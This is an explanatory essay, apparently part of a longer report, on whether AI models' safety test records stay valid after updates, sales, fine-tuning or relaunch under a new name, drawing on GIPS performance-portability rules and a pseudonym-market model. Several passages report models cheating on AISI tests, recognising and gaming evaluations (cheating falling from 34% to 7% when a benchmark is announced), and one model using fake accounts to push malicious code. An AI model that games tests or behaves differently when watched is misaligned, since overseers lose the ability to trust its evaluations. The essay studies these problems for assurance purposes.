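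By contrast, an old record would have been a good guide to how often OpenAI's models broke the rules of AISI's cybersecurity tests. The rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. With 475 runs of each model, differences this small could easily be chance. The three models differed less on this measure than two checkpoints of Mythos Preview did on the network attack, so a version number is a poor guide to whether an old result still holds.

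Some updates come out without a matching record. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the British testing body, in September, the first time it had kept a model from AISI before release. An insurer that relied on AISI's results for Mythos 5 had to decide for itself whether they applied to Mythos 5.1.

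### How much old test runs are worth

A worked example shows what such a decision involves. Suppose Calder runs Osprey 4 on 3,000 independent file-handling tasks and it never deletes anything by mistake. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

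(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 runs, the bound is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so a customer with a million such tasks a year could still face up to about 1,000 deletions.

The runs have to be independent. If Calder had repeated 60 tasks 50 times each, it would have learned a lot about those 60 tasks and much less about the rest of its customers' work.

Now Calder updates the model. If the insurer counts the old runs at half weight, they count as 1,500 runs and the bound doubles to 0.2%. Calder could bring it back to 0.1% with 1,500 new runs if none failed. If the update changed how the model handles files, the old bound doesn't apply to the new version, and Calder needs 3,000 new runs.

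Frequent updates quickly weaken a record. If each update halves the weight of all earlier runs, five updates reduce the 3,000 runs to the equivalent of 94, and the bound rises to about 3%. New tests offset only part of this loss. If Calder adds 500 clean runs after every update, the weighted total settles near 1,000 runs (500 + 250 + 125 + …) and the bound at about 0.3%, however many years Calder keeps testing.

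The weight is a judgement about how similar the two versions are. No formula gives the right value, and Calder would like it to be high. Half weight is also a bad way to express a 50% chance that the update changed everything. If the update did change everything, the old bound of 0.1% no longer holds and nobody knows the failure rate. Reporting a bound of 0.2% would hide that possibility, which an insurer most needs to know about.

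A small retest can detect a large rise in the failure rate. If the update had raised the rate to 1%, 300 new runs would include at least one failure about 95% of the time. Calder could do 300 runs after every update, and the full 3,000 only after a large change or when the smaller retest found a failure. A relying party could require this without seeing the weights or knowing what Calder had changed.

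### Models that suspect a test

These calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which has become harder to defend. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. AISI published them on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected.

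A model that considers whether it is in a test doesn't necessarily decide that it is, or act differently as a result. Anthropic has tried to measure how often this awareness affects what a model does. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal states examined transcripts of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises the system card for not reporting whether the choices were better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell in which direction to correct the results.

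One small experiment measured the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models tasks designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without a sentence announcing that the task was part of a benchmark. The announcement reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a minor update changed both the model's behaviour and how far anyone can trust a test of it. A tester who announced the benchmark would have measured Fable 5.1 fairly well but understated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

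The same problem affects comparisons over time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that some newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 but disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains it. A track record that improves from one version to the next could reflect either. Test awareness in Chinese models also rose from almost nothing to near American levels within months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026).

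For Osprey 4, the most pessimistic approach ignores every run in which the model considered whether it was in a test. At AISI's rate of 96%, only 120 of the 3,000 clean runs would remain, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. This is too harsh if the model behaves the same way whatever it suspects, or if it is just as suspicious when working for real customers, but someone would have to show that either is true. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its own risk report that test awareness could weaken behavioural tests as evidence. For the same reason, records of real use become more valuable, including the incident reports that developers now mostly keep private.

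### When an investment manager changes firms

The investment industry has argued for decades over a version of the change-of-owner question, which is whether a firm that hires a successful fund manager should be able to advertise the manager's past results. CFA Institute's *Guidance Statement on Performance Record Portability* explains that it shouldn't always be able to, because past results come from people, process, discipline and strategy, which may not all move with the manager.

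The institute's voluntary rules for reporting returns, known as GIPS, set four conditions. Under CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), a new firm may join an old record to its own only if:

1. It employs substantially all of the people who made the investment decisions.
2. Their decision-making process remains substantially intact and independent within the new firm.
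3. It has records that support the past results.
4. There is no break between the old record and the new one.

The firm must meet these conditions separately for each fund or group of similar portfolios. ACA Global's *GIPS Standards Performance Record Portability* explains that the firm must carry over the group's whole history, including accounts that have since closed, so it can't pick only the best accounts. If only the fourth condition fails, the firm may still show the old results, but it must present them separately from the new ones. CFA Institute's *Q & A Database* notes that most cases don't meet all the conditions.

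The rule against joining records after a break would matter for AI too. Suppose Osprey 4 failed in two of 10,000 tasks under Calder and, after a sale and a month out of service, in eight of 2,000 tasks under the buyer. The combined failure rate is about 0.08%, which looks excellent. If the rates are shown separately, as 0.02% and 0.4%, a customer can see that the system now fails 20 times as often.

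For an AI system, the closest equivalent of the decision-makers is the weights, together with the people who write its instructions and respond when something goes wrong. The process includes the tools, safeguards and monitoring. The conditions fit some kinds of transfer much better than others:

| GIPS condition | Model sold to a new owner | Copy run by another company | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
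| Same decision-makers | The weights are the same, but the staff may not move | The weights are the same, but the staff usually differ | The weights have changed, perhaps only slightly |
| Same process | Only if the buyer keeps the instructions, tools and safeguards | Rarely, since the other company builds its own setup | Possibly, but the new training may weaken the safeguards |
| Supporting records | Only if the sale includes the transcripts and the right to use them | Usually only what the original developer published | Records of the new training, but perhaps not of the original tests |
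| No break | Yes, if the service and its logs continue | The copy's own record starts on the day someone first runs it | There is a break until someone repeats the tests |

A sale that changes only the shareholders comes closest to meeting the conditions. Even then, Calder's reputation for reporting incidents promptly wouldn't pass to the buyer, which would have to earn its own. Access to the supporting records could be the hardest condition to meet, because Fenwick holds the transcripts under a contract with Calder, and a developer's legal duty to retain files doesn't give a buyer access to them.

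Copies of one AI system can run at 1,000 firms at once, which has no equivalent in fund management. If the copies have identical weights and similar setups, a failure in one is evidence about the others. An insurer covering one copy should therefore ask about failures in all of them, whoever owns them. GIPS offers no guidance on this because it treats a record as belonging to one firm at a time.

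Whether a record still applies after fine-tuning depends largely on what the new training changed. Teaching Osprey 4 a company's product names probably doesn't affect its hacking ability, but if the company trains it to refuse fewer requests, the old refusal test results no longer apply. For certain new funds with no history, GIPS recommends that the firm show the record of a fund with the same or a similar strategy, if it has one. The seller of a fine-tuned model could likewise show the original model's results under the original's name. GIPS also forbids joining actual returns to hypothetical past ones. An equivalent rule for AI would forbid mixing laboratory scores with results from real use.

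Signatures can make a log look continuous even though the agent has changed hands. The IETF draft *The Agent Record* acknowledges that an operator with full control can make an agent do anything. A buyer who received the agent's key could continue the same log with different weights, so the log would need an entry for each change of weights or owner.

Economists have found that people who can sell a good name when they leave a market have a reason to behave well until then. Similarly, Calder would have less reason to look after Osprey 4's record in the months before a sale if the record were worthless to a buyer. But names can also pass from skilled owners to less skilled ones, which makes every name a weaker signal.

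### Starting again under a new name

GIPS restricts managers who want to bring a record with them, but it doesn't force them to bring a bad one. AI agents are also much easier to relaunch than an investment career. If customers learned about the deleted files, the owner of an Osprey 4 agent could register it again as Kestrel 1. Comparing hashes would expose an exact copy, but would miss a copy with even one weight changed.

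*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market where anyone can drop a name and start again under a new one. In each round, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 2 points, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see the history of every name but not who is behind it. In each round, some players leave for good and the same number of new ones arrive.

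Players with permanent names can cooperate almost all the time, because anyone who cheats will suffer for it in the next round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can collect the extra point and return looking exactly like an honest newcomer. A threat by everyone to stop cooperating after any offence works only if nobody ever makes a mistake, and in a large market somebody makes one in almost every round.

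What does work is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who must put up with it to earn a good name. Someone who cheats and starts again has to pay the dues again, which cancels the gain. If a tenth of the players leave in each round, established players need to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time. The average payoff falls from 1 to:

1 − α/(2 − α)

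where α is the share of players who leave in each round. With α at 0.1 the loss is about 5%, and at 0.25 it is about 14%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can do much better in a large market with occasional mistakes. Established players must expect to earn more than newcomers, or cheating and returning would pay, and taking from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that difference.

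This hurts honest developers of new agents, because customers can't distinguish them from cheats using new names. Dues could be low prices, small jobs or a trial period like the one Stone suggests for agents that arrive from another marketplace. The formula also implies that the loss is greater when participants come and go quickly. Developers replace AI models every few months, so a large share of agents may be new at any time.

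Real markets are more complicated than this model. Friedman and Resnick cite two eBay studies suggesting that, for some products, bad reviews lower a seller's prices while good ones have no clear effect. In such a market, a blank record is worth almost as much as a good one, so the owner of a failed agent has a strong incentive to relaunch it under a new identity.

An entry fee could replace dues without waste, because the money only changes hands. But one fee can't suit both wealthy and poor players. In an example from the paper, wealthy players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do, and players stay for ten rounds on average. A fee must be more than 100 to cancel a wealthy player's gain from cheating, but a poor player stays away because they can expect to earn only about 10 in total. A marketplace for AI agents would face the same problem, since a fee that deters a large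 company from cheating could exclude a student with a good idea.

Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is an identifier that each person can get only once in each market. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying and signs the new identifier without seeing it, much as someone could sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The identifier doesn't reveal the person's real name, and nobody can get a second one for the same market. Players who refuse to use one show that they want to be able to disappear, and others treat them accordingly.

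For AI, the intermediary would have to issue these identifiers to owners rather than to agents, because an owner can make any number of agents. Kestrel 1 would then carry the same owner identifier as the agent that deleted the files, even if their hashes differed. Companies can also create new companies cheaply, so the intermediary would need to find out who ultimately controls each applicant. New York already requires large developers to disclose who owns them, but an agent's owner could be an individual, so a rule for large developers would not cover every owner.
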